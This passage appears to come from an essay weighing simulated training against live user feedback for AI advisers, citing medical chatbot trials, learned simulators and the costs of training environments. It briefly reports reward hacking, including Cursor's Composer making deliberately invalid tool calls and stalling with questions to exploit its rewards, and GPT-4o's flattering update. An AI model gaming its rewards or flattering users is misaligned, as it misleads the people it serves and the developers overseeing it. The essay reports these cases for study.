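The makers could train the adviser to copy good doctors instead of searching a simulator, but errors can compound here too. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a learner departs from an expert's choice with average probability e per step, in the situations the expert meets, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described a way of learning by interaction whose extra loss can grow only in proportion to eT. If e is 0.001, T is 100 and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, these limits are 10 and 0.1.

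The figure of 10 comes from mistakes made early. A learner with these numbers makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If all the mistakes occur at the first step, one attempt in ten goes wrong there. The learner is then in a situation the expert never faced, so it has no example to copy and may keep making mistakes for all 100 steps.

In the interactive method, the learner makes the decisions, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The researchers add these answers to the training data and repeat the process. The lower limit depends on the expert always being available to answer and on a single mistake being easy to repair. If a mistake ruins everything that follows, interaction has no guaranteed advantage.

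Foster, Block and Misra narrowed the gap in 2024. They showed that the error from copying an expert can also grow in proportion to the number of steps, if training uses the logarithmic score and the expert follows a fixed rule that the learner can represent. Doctors often don't meet that condition, because they respond to things missing from the files, such as a patient's frailty.

A ban on advice feedback rules out using the interactive method with real patients, because the situations the learner gets into would result from its own advice. The makers could instead ask doctors how they would treat simulated patients. The doctors' answers would be sound for the patients they were shown, but the simulator might have modelled those patients' conditions incorrectly, so its errors would still get into the advice.

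### What learned simulators can do now

The best results so far come from simulators of computer systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes language models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. The team trained them on more than 10 million records of real interactions in seven areas, including terminals, web search and phone apps.

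The team first used the larger simulator for OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle tasks such as scheduling and email. From a small pool of real records, they generated 4,000 simulated environments and used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter agent in them, for up to 50 turns at a time. The agent's score rose 4.3 points on the Claw-Eval benchmark, from 65.4 to 69.7, and 7.1 points on QwenClawBench, from 47.9 to 55.0. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the score rose 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and did not improve on QwenClawBench, so the quality of the simulator mattered a great deal.

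In a second experiment, an agent trained on simulated web searches scored 50.3% on a test of real searching, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. The result is surprising because a simulated search engine can hardly be more realistic than a real one.

The simulator had a different advantage because the team could make it difficult on purpose. They instructed it to leave complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open the pages. By the end of training, it did this about four times per task. The agent with the live search engine often found enough in the results and opened fewer pages as training went on.

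The team also found that simulated training works only if the simulator gets a detailed enough description of the environment's starting state. In tests of agents that use outside software tools, training in a simulator without special instructions lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5, which the team attributes to a lack of grounding. When the simulator was also told how to behave at each turn, including which errors to introduce, the score rose to 36.1.

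The simulators behind these gains were far from exact. The best one scored 58.7 out of 100 overall, and only 37.8 on web search, when another model compared its predictions with what the real environments had returned. An agent could still learn to search by practicing in it, because the skill of searching does not depend on particular facts. The researchers had the simulator invent facts, such as a ranking of smartphones that don't exist, so that the agent could not answer from memory. An adviser that practiced in an invented hospital might learn to ask for the right tests, but it would not learn whether treatment B works better than treatment A.

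A hospital would also struggle to provide the detailed starting state, because nobody can list everything about a patient that affects recovery the way a program can list the files on a computer.

Other results fit this pattern. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators built from language models, reports a case in which simulated training beat real training on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. This may be because the simulator responded more consistently than the noisy real environment. The survey also describes a recurring failure called hallucination drift, the same weakness that made the robots fall. An agent explores states absent from the simulator's training data, and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment.

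### Whether the world is too complex to simulate

Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba, argue in *Grounded Scaling* (2026) that simulators have limits that better engineering will not remove. They think AI systems should learn from real commercial outcomes, such as whether a payment clears or a parcel arrives. They accept that simulation has succeeded with robot hands, four-legged robots and self-driving cars, but give three reasons why it is not enough.

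The first is that a simulator can produce only the situations its physics and library of objects allow, whereas real markets and factories keep producing situations no designer foresaw. This is a serious problem for an adviser, because it needs a simulator most when a plan is new. A simulator learned from data has no fixed library, but the walking robots show that it can still omit a whole kind of event.

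Ding and Wang's second reason is that a simulator checks success against its own rules, so its makers discover its errors only in expensive real trials. An adviser without feedback is worse off than a robot because it has no access to some of those trials.

Third, the designers of a simulator have to specify the reward, and a system may find ways to earn it that they didn't intend. In a real market, they can observe the reward. This problem matters less in the hospital, where recovery is fairly easy to define, than in advice about a career or a marriage.

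The paper proposes experiments comparing real environments with simulation but reports no results from them. The Qwen team's search experiment is evidence against the claim that training in real environments always works better, but not against the claim that simulators leave things out.

Richard Sutton, who like Silver wants AI systems to learn from experience, takes a stronger position in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. "The world is infinitely complex and any simulation of it is microscopic," he says. He argues that the world contains many other minds, so it must be far more complex than any one of them, and any model of it is only a rough approximation that needs constant updating. He asks how anyone could make artificial data about what his interviewers are thinking, which matters to him because he is talking to them about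 investment.

The interviewer objects that newer self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to build agents that learn continually, replies that engineers must have repaired those simulators many times after seeing what went wrong on real roads. He accepts simulation but wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience, so that they can correct faults without waiting for an engineer to notice them.

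A simulator can leave out details of a complex world and still give good advice. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static would copy the room poorly but value every plan correctly, because the static doesn't affect anything that matters. Similarly, the hospital's simulator can ignore the color of the walls.

It is hard to know in advance what can be left out. Lee and colleagues give an artificial example in which each of two options has one result that matters and ten details that don't. The better option succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the irrelevant details are much more common with the worse option. A crude model that must describe all eleven with a single rate gives the better option 16% and the worse one 85%, so it always picks the worse one. A model fitted only to the result that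 matters would choose correctly. Sutton's objection is therefore strongest where nobody knows which details matter, as is often the case when advice depends on what other people think.

### Repairing the simulator, and what an oracle may use

One remedy is to vary the simulator at random during training, so that a plan has to succeed in many slightly different worlds. The makers of the treatment adviser could simulate hospitals where B helps anywhere from 50% to 80% of patients, and look for a plan that does well in all of them. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports evidence that variation helps, from agents that practiced with a simulated user. When the user's replies varied little, the agents earned higher rewards in training, but their real competence declined because they had adapted to that particular simulator. More varied replies reduced the problem.

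An oracle without advice feedback can use this method because it requires no new data from the world. However, the method takes more simulated runs, and the resulting plan is a compromise that may not be the best one for any actual hospital. Random variation also cannot protect against conditions outside the range the makers chose. If they never think to vary the harm from switching drugs, switching will be safe in every simulated hospital.

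Another remedy is to train several simulators and penalize plans for which their predictions differ. Suppose five simulators predict recovery rates of 90, 88, 91, 89 and 92% for one plan, and 99, 98, 70, 99 and 94% for another. The second plan has the higher average, 92% against 90%. A cautious adviser could instead compare the lowest predictions and choose the first plan, because its lowest is 88% and the second plan's is 70%.

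An oracle can do this too, because the simulators can all learn from existing records. It takes several times as much training, and it favors plans close to current practice, where there are enough data for the simulators to agree. It also fails if the simulators are all wrong about the same thing. The walking-robot study rebuilt its model with five prediction heads, each making its own forecast, but trained all of them on the same data, which included no falls. Under one of the resulting policies the robot fell in every episode, and under another it never fell because it stood still.

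The makers could also have the adviser plan over fewer steps. At a step error of 1%, the estimate of a three-month plan's value can be off by only about 1%, and after three months the adviser could make a new plan from the patient's actual condition. A ban on advice feedback allows this, because the adviser would read about the patient's condition without training on it. However, an adviser that looks only three months ahead cannot consider harm that appears after a year.

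Of these remedies, only periodic correction against real data can reveal a fault nobody suspected. Dann and colleagues set it up as a contest in which one program improves the simulator while another looks for policies that expose its errors. In small control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most.

Their guarantees depend on a number κ, which measures how well the data cover the situations a plan leads to. If a plan uses a combination of drugs for 20% of decisions but only 1% of the recorded decisions used it, κ is at least 20, and the guaranteed limit on the error is 20 times as high as it would be if the records matched the plan. If no record contains the combination, there is no guarantee. To solve this, Dann and colleagues propose collecting data wherever the simulator's errors are largest.

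An oracle may use only part of this remedy. Its makers can keep correcting the simulator with new passive outcomes, but those rarely include the unusual plans a search would find. The most useful data would come from doctors who followed such a plan on the adviser's recommendation. A strict ban excludes those data, but the rule for the Scientist AI would allow them.

A separate program could choose which plans to test, so that the results would not come from the adviser's advice. But the hospital would then have to give patients treatments chosen because the simulator predicts their effects least reliably, and an ethics committee would probably approve few of them.

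The same restriction affects the final check before release. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of simulators for robots, points out that a model used to train a policy cannot certify it, because training has fitted the policy to the same errors that the check should find. Robot makers can run the policy on a real robot. The adviser's makers can test it on trials kept out of the simulator's training data, or in a second simulator built from different records. Neither test covers a plan that no one has tried, and a strict ban prevents the makers from trying such a plan on patients to decide which version to release.

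## How well simulated people stand in for those who take advice

An adviser only produces text, so its effect depends on what people tell it, how they read the answer and whether they act on it. Its simulator therefore has to include those people. In medicine, for example, a simulator that got every patient's illness right would still need to include the doctor using the advice. An agent can often be trained without simulated people, since a coding agent that runs its own tests gets the same result whoever asked for the program, but an agent that takes requests from customers still needs someone to practice on. Medicine has the best evidence on simulated advice-takers, because researchers have tested similar systems on simulated patients, actors and real people.

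### A model that plays both doctor and patient

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. To train the first version, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024) had transcripts of almost 99,000 real medical visits, but these covered too few conditions and were full of slang, interruptions and unclear references. The researchers therefore had the model generate consultations of its own.

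For each illness, the system searched the web for typical patients, symptoms and treatments, and AMIE turned the results into a fictional case. AMIE then played a patient who knew the case, a doctor who did not, a moderator who decided when the conversation was over, and a critic who knew the true diagnosis and commented on the doctor's questions and manner. The doctor used these comments in a new conversation with the same patient, and went through this cycle twice. Tu and colleagues trained the model on the improved conversations and used it to generate the next batch. Each batch had 11,686 conversations covering 5,230 conditions.

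A ban on advice feedback allows this kind of training, because no real person received the advice. But the simulated patients were easy to advise. They were instructed to answer honestly, and the same model played both doctor and patient, which probably made misunderstandings rare. The conversation normally ended once the doctor had given a diagnosis and a treatment plan and the patient had no more questions. The simulation didn't include what the patient did next, so a patient who thanked the doctor and then ignored the advice would have looked like a success.

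Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with 20 actors, who played patients in 149 cases. Each case involved one text consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, and the actors didn't know which was which. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat, which probably held them back. According to an automated check, AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it read the doctors' conversations as when it read its own, so its advantage in accuracy seems to have come from interpreting the answers rather than from asking better questions.

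### AMIE's first real patients

Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with a later version of AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, 88 had a final diagnosis that AMIE had listed as a possibility, and 73 had one that was among its top three. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

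The patients tended to give AMIE's conversations lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought that it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of simulated consultations. Physicians who read the conversations also rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four measures that both groups used, including empathy. A simulated critic that judged conversations the way physicians do could miss what bothered the patients.

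Some patients also came with problems other than the ones the clinic had on file. Two had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded, although the clinic had recorded other reasons for their visits. An actor with a prepared case doesn't bring up a different problem unless someone writes it into the script.

The study provides little evidence about AMIE's original training method, because this version used Google's Gemini 2.5 models without further medical training. Its developers refined its instructions with clinical experts and simulated patients. The study also had no comparison group, and the supervising physician corrected any errors after each chat. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans, so nobody could follow them. The results are good evidence that a system refined with simulated patients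 can talk safely with real ones under supervision, but they don't show what would happen if people took its advice.

A later Google trial did include a comparison group. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparison*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 American adults who were preparing for a medical visit. Some used a plain Gemini chatbot, while others used one instructed to take them through several steps, such as describing their symptoms and listing questions for the doctor. In surveys after the conversations, 73.8% of responses from users of the instructed chatbot indicated that they felt prepared, against 57.0% from users of the plain one. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the conversations and rated the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of those with the instructed chatbot and 50.6% of those with the plain one.

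Patients and clinicians both preferred the structured chatbot on average, but their ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. The test was for at least a moderate correlation, above 0.3, so there may still be a weak one. Even so, a developer could not safely use clinicians' ratings to predict patients' ratings. People finished the planned preparation in only 500 of the 866 conversations, whereas nothing in the instructions for AMIE's first simulated patients would have made them lose interest halfway.

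### Where the advice gets lost

The most direct comparison of real and simulated advice-takers is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine the problems were their own. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

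Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the cases directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
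|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right level of care about as often as people without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The models had the necessary knowledge, but much of it didn't reach people, for two reasons. The first is that real people often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description.

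Information was also lost after the models gave their advice, since a relevant condition appeared in people's final answers only about half as often as in the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people had trouble telling which ones to believe. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

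The simulated people revealed part of this problem. They named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone, so a developer who used them would have learned that the conversation was causing errors. But they chose the level of care as well as the models did alone, so the developer would have seen no problem there.

The simulation also poorly predicted which cases real people would find hard. Bean and colleagues measured how much real people's scores rose across the ten cases as simulated people's scores rose. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated people scored ten points higher on one case than on another, real people did too. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so a ten-point difference in simulated people's scores predicted a difference of only two or three points in real people's. For naming conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and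 −0.01, so simulated people's scores were not useful for predicting real people's. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases for each model. Simulated people also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated people chose the right level of care or none did.

A simulator that overstated every result by the same amount would still identify the best version of an adviser, but one that misjudges how people react may not. In the earlier hospital example, 60 patients in 100 recover on A, the doctors' habitual choice, and 70 on B. Suppose one version of the adviser recommends B in 95% of cases, with a long explanation, and another recommends it in 85%, with a short one. The extra recoveries per 100 patients from either version equal ten times the share of cases in which it recommends B, times the share of those recommendations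 that doctors follow.

If simulated doctors follow 90% of the recommendations from either version, the version with long recommendations appears better, with 68.6 recoveries against 67.7. But if real doctors follow 40% of the long recommendations and 70% of the short ones, the version with short recommendations is better, with 66.0 recoveries against 63.8. The simulation gives the wrong ranking even though its medical facts are perfect in this example.

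The participants in the Oxford study weren't ill, and they might have tried harder if they had been. The researchers ran the human experiment in the autumn of 2024, with models that are now old. They used only one model and one set of instructions to simulate people. Newer models may ask better questions and be better at imitating confused patients. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher scores on medical tests would lead to better results with real users.

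Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, ran into this problem in practice while developing AI Consult, an assistant for its clinicians. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first built decision trees into its electronic records to give reminders about common conditions, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of situations that clinicians met.

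Penda then tried an early assistant that used a language model. Penda saw some improvements in care after clinicians received its feedback, but still had to get more of them to use it. The assistant also had to step in at important decisions without causing alert fatigue, where people see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. A simulated clinician who reads every warning would not reveal that problem. Penda used its experience with this version to develop the next one, a good and ordinary engineering practice that a strict ban on advice feedback would rule out.

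### Simulated customers with real histories

Simulated people have done much better at predicting what customers will like. *AgentSociety Challenge* (Yan, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 295 teams used data from Yelp, Amazon and the book site Goodreads. In one part, the teams' programs had to predict the star rating and review that a particular user would give a product or business. In the other, they had to rank 20 items so that the one the user had chosen came near the top.

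The organizers scored the programs on both real and simulated users. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97 across 179 submissions to the first part and 0.92 across 196 submissions to the second (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The organizers then checked whether a mixture of real and simulated users or another sample of real users better predicted scores on a fresh sample of real users. For reviews, the mixture did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.73. For recommendations, its advantage was much larger, at 0.76 against 0.58.

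Adding simulated users to a sample of real ones can make a test more realistic, because a single real sample can be unrepresentative and simulated users can even out some of its peculiarities. One program, for example, did badly on one sample of real users and very well on another.

This result doesn't contradict the Oxford study, because Yan and colleagues compared many programs on the same task, while Bean and colleagues compared cases that people found more or less difficult. The competition also had a large collection of users' past reviews, and its users only had to have tastes, not describe a problem, understand an answer or carry out a plan. The real reviews and choices were passive outcomes, since they existed before any program made a recommendation. A developer could therefore use the same method without advice feedback, but it would not show whether people would follow a new recommendation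 or be glad they had.

Researchers are using simulated users more often but have not settled how far to trust them. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on recommender systems that use language-model agents. The share of papers in which the agents simulate users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025, yet the survey lists matching simulated users to real ones among the field's unresolved problems.

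### Advice to a program that can be run again

An adviser doesn't need a simulated user if its real user is a program. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, October 2026) describes a small language model that advises a financial research agent. The agent answers questions about companies by searching filings and other sources. It stays unchanged throughout, and the adviser outputs only guidance, which the agent may follow or ignore.

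Koyluoglu first ran the agent on training questions and had a language model describe what went wrong in each failure. These descriptions led to a list of specific fixes and a few general strategies, such as using only structured sources instead of web search. The agent then answered each of 1,819 questions under four strategies, one of which was to change nothing. Each of the 7,276 runs took about four minutes and cost about a dollar. Another model, which could see the grading criteria and the results of every run, selected the advice that would have helped most. The adviser learned to produce that advice from the question alone.

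On a public test of 220 financial questions, the agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria with advice and 52.9% without it. The training data depends on comparing two options from the same starting point, which no hospital can do with two treatments for the same patient.

Running the advisee also revealed reactions that would have been hard to guess. In a simulated online shop, a small agent often bought the right product in the wrong size or color. Telling it to inspect all the options and click every required one did not help, but telling it exactly which button to click, such as "xx-large", raised its score by 8.9 points out of 100. Someone inventing a simulated shopper from common sense would probably have expected the general instruction to work too.

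Even a program may not react the same way twice. On a test of writing database queries, choosing the best recorded strategy for each question seemed to offer a gain of 20.1 percentage points. When Koyluoglu reran those strategies, the gain was only 11.3 points, so almost half of the apparent benefit was luck. A developer can measure this luck by repeating the runs, but can't repeat a case with a patient who has already recovered or died.

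This adviser did learn from advice feedback in the strict sense. Koyluoglu saved several versions during training, ran the agent with advice from each, and kept the one that helped the agent most, even if another was better at reproducing the advice in the training data. This gives little reason to worry about steering, because the score came from fixed grading criteria, not the agent's approval.

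### Rehearsals and trials

The evidence supports using simulated people for rehearsal, which can give an adviser practice at asking one question at a time, covering rare illnesses and ending a conversation properly. Simulated people are also useful for finding major faults. If an adviser misses an emergency when an honest and patient simulated user describes every symptom, it will probably miss it with real people too. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because real users may be less cooperative.

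Some problems became clear only with real people. Patients trusted AMIE less than actors had, and members of the public did worse at choosing a level of care than simulated people using the same models. Once researchers knew about distrust or forgetfulness, they could add it to a simulator, but they would still need to find out how common it is and which kinds of advice make it worse.

Trials of other advisers could supply some of those numbers. Bean and colleagues collected 1,800 responses from people who had consulted a language model. These are passive outcomes for the makers of a new adviser, because their system didn't influence them. The makers could adjust their simulated patients to leave out symptoms and reject good suggestions as often as the real participants did. But the adjusted patients might still react to the new adviser differently than real people would, because it would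 phrase its advice differently and might be more persuasive.

The only direct check is a trial of the new adviser itself. Researchers can keep the patients' reactions out of training, much as the Boston study measured AMIE's conversations without retraining it on them. Hospitals can still learn from the trial about a fault that didn't show up in simulation.

A strict ban would also limit how makers use a trial's results. The Google study of visit preparation tested a standard and a concise version of the structured chatbot, which performed similarly. If patients had clearly preferred one, the ban would have forbidden Google from choosing it for release on that basis, which is how OpenAI came to release its flattering update to GPT-4o. The ban would also forbid makers from revising and retesting a failed adviser until a version passed. Repeated attempts would favor whatever raised an adviser's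 score, including persuasiveness if the trial measured how many people followed the advice.

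## What the substitute for feedback costs

According to premise 5, replacing the missing feedback costs more than learning from use. An adviser's makers have to build a simulator, pay experts to write and grade the exercises, buy computing for every simulated episode, keep the simulator up to date and run a final trial. Some of these items have market prices, because AI companies already buy simulated workplaces to train agents. A simulated patient who ignores good advice has no market price, so anyone estimating the cost of an adviser's simulator has to guess from the price of simulated software.

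### Simulated workplaces and their tasks

In this trade, an environment is usually a copy of some software where a model can practice tasks. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which is typically a program or another model. Barber and Denain, who surveyed the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

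Barber and Denain got answers from 18 people at companies that build or buy environments. Several put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and one said $20,000 was possible but rare. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT agent. One interviewee gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office messaging program. A more faithful copy can therefore cost 15 times as much, even for software, which is much easier to copy than a hospital. Buyers who want an environment to themselves pay four or five times as much as those who share it.

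Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that the company was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both sums are small beside the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

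### Experts, computing and upkeep

Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, now grades medical answers from AI models (Gold 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, CNN). She works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. The experts agree on a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and the model learns to write answers that score well on it. Experts can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour, and in February Mercor's chief executive said the company was paying them more than $1 million a day in total. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that make large general-purpose models.

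Experts are too expensive to grade everything. If a doctor charged $150 an hour and spent half an hour on each simulated consultation, grading 10 million of them would cost $750 million. Developers can instead pay experts to write a rubric and have a model apply it. But a system may then find ways to score well without giving good advice, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as a top concern, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for it. Bengio and colleagues would not use human ratings to reward their predictor at all, so expert grading could not replace the missing feedback in their design.

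Estimates of computing costs vary widely. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and uses 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $7.50 an attempt and $480 a task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells environments, and it uses this figure to argue that developers should spend more on them. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks an estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task is ten to a hundred times too low, because developers probably want about 10,000 attempts per task.

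Environments also lose value. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that as models improve, vendors hurry to sell an environment to as many customers as possible before it becomes worthless. A model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task it always solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. An adviser's simulator can also go out of date because the world changes. If a new drug replaces treatment B, developers have to rebuild the simulated hospital even if the adviser has not improved. With a live product, users start asking about the new drug on their own.

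The cost of the final trial is the hardest to estimate. Suppose the hospitals want to check that the adviser raises recoveries from 60 to 65 in 100, the gain in the first treatment example. They would need about 1,470 patients with the adviser and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain by the usual statistical standard. At an invented cost of $1,000 per patient, the trial would cost about $3 million. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many patients and cost about $12 million.

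### What a product collects from its users

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described how it retrains its model, Composer, on data from live use. Composer is an agent because it edits the user's code itself. But the user can keep or discard the edits, much as a doctor can follow or ignore a recommendation.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of conversation between users and the current version of Composer, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs tests to catch any decline and releases the new version if the results are good.

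In live comparisons, Cursor reported that this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor does not say what they cost. But a hospital trial would need thousands of patients to detect changes of this size, while Cursor can collect the evidence from its users as they work.

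Jackson and colleagues give accuracy as their main reason for using live data. They can simulate the user's computer well, but find it much harder to simulate the person using it. The Oxford study of medical advice found a similar gap between simulated and real people.

Live feedback has drawbacks too. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of conversations, which a company with few users could not collect. Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the rewards.

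Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. That is plausible when a model writes code that doesn't run, but it was less true of the GPT-4o update that flattered people, because the users who tried it before launch liked it.

There is also a market for records of what users do. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, cites people familiar with the industry who say that a record of one user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or very roughly $150 to $450. A record of an entire work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan. The founder of one profitable app asked a friend at the AI company DeepSeek for advice about technology. The friend told him to sell data instead of making products, and the prices tempted him.

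An adviser's makers could buy such records even under a strict ban on advice feedback, but they would be paying for data that a competitor collects from its own customers. A million records would cost $150 million to $450 million, so for most purposes a simulator would be cheaper.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented, but they are close enough to real prices to show which items matter most. Suppose an adviser's makers spend $20 million on a simulator with 10,000 tasks, at $2,000 per task. They run 1,000 episodes of each task, or 10 million in total, at $2 per episode. For comparison, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives average costs of $0.44 and $4.14 per task for two coding agents in use.

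A competitor trains on the results of its own advice. Its users have already paid for the answers, so it spends only an extra 5 cents per outcome to store the conversation, match it to a result and turn that result into a reward. The comparison leaves out the cost of updating the models, which both companies have to pay.

Finally, suppose the simulator has faults that live feedback would have corrected. If these faults spoil one answer in 100, each spoiled answer costs the user $20, and the adviser gives 100 million answers before it is replaced, users lose $20 million in total.

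| Cost per episode or outcome | Simulator built once | Simulator rebuilt once | Live outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $2 | $4 | None |
| Running or recording | $2 | $2 | $0.05 |
| Training cost | $4 | $6 | $0.05 |
| Loss from the simulator's remaining errors | $2 | $2 | None |
| Total | $6 | $8 | $0.05 |

Training on live outcomes can cost less than training on simulated episodes even if each outcome is much less informative. If the simulator lasts, the competitor could use 80 live outcomes for every simulated episode before its training cost as much. That number rises to 120 if the simulator has to be rebuilt. Using Mechanize's figure of $7.50 an attempt would raise the training cost in the first column to $9.50 and the number of live outcomes to 190.

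The loss from errors depends almost entirely on the field. In a hospital, a spoiled answer could easily cost $2,000 instead of $20. The loss would then be $200 per episode, and the price of the simulator would hardly matter.

The table assumes that learning from users does no harm. The simulated adviser's total disadvantage in the first column is $59.5 million, or about 60 cents for each of the 100 million answers. That disadvantage would disappear if live training taught the competitor to flatter its users and so made each of its answers worth 60 cents less to them. But the users would bear that loss, and the competitor would still have saved the $40 million that a simulator costs.

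### Agents also train in simulators

The comparison also overlooks that the competitor almost always needs a simulator too. The environments that Barber and Denain priced are mostly for agents, and Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments before adding live data. A new product has no users to learn from, and few people would keep using one that had learned nothing before release.

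The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, explains why an agent's developers avoid training it only in the real world. The team's agent searches the web and writes research reports. Real websites change during training, so the agent's experience shifts for reasons unrelated to its progress. Every request to an outside service costs money, which makes large-scale trial and error too expensive, and exploration carries risks. A simulated environment is stable, fast and cheap, but it covers less and differs from reality.

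The team therefore uses three kinds of environment: imagined, simulated and real. In the imagined environment, which is the cheapest, the model makes up a sequence of actions from what it already knows and gets no response. The team generates most of its early training data in the imagined and simulated environments. It then tests training methods in the simulator and uses the ones that worked for the final training in the real environment.

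The Qwen team want their simulator, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, to make exercises deliberately harder and to let agents practice work in which real actions would be irreversible. They state that it is not meant to reduce costs, and they had to run real software, including Android on virtual machines, to collect much of the data it learned from.

If both kinds of system need a simulator, the adviser's only extra disadvantage is that it lacks the correction an agent gets afterwards from real use. Suppose the competitor in the example also spends $40 million on simulated training, then spends $500,000 to collect 10 million live outcomes and halves the $20 million loss from errors. The adviser's disadvantage falls from $59.5 million to $9.5 million.

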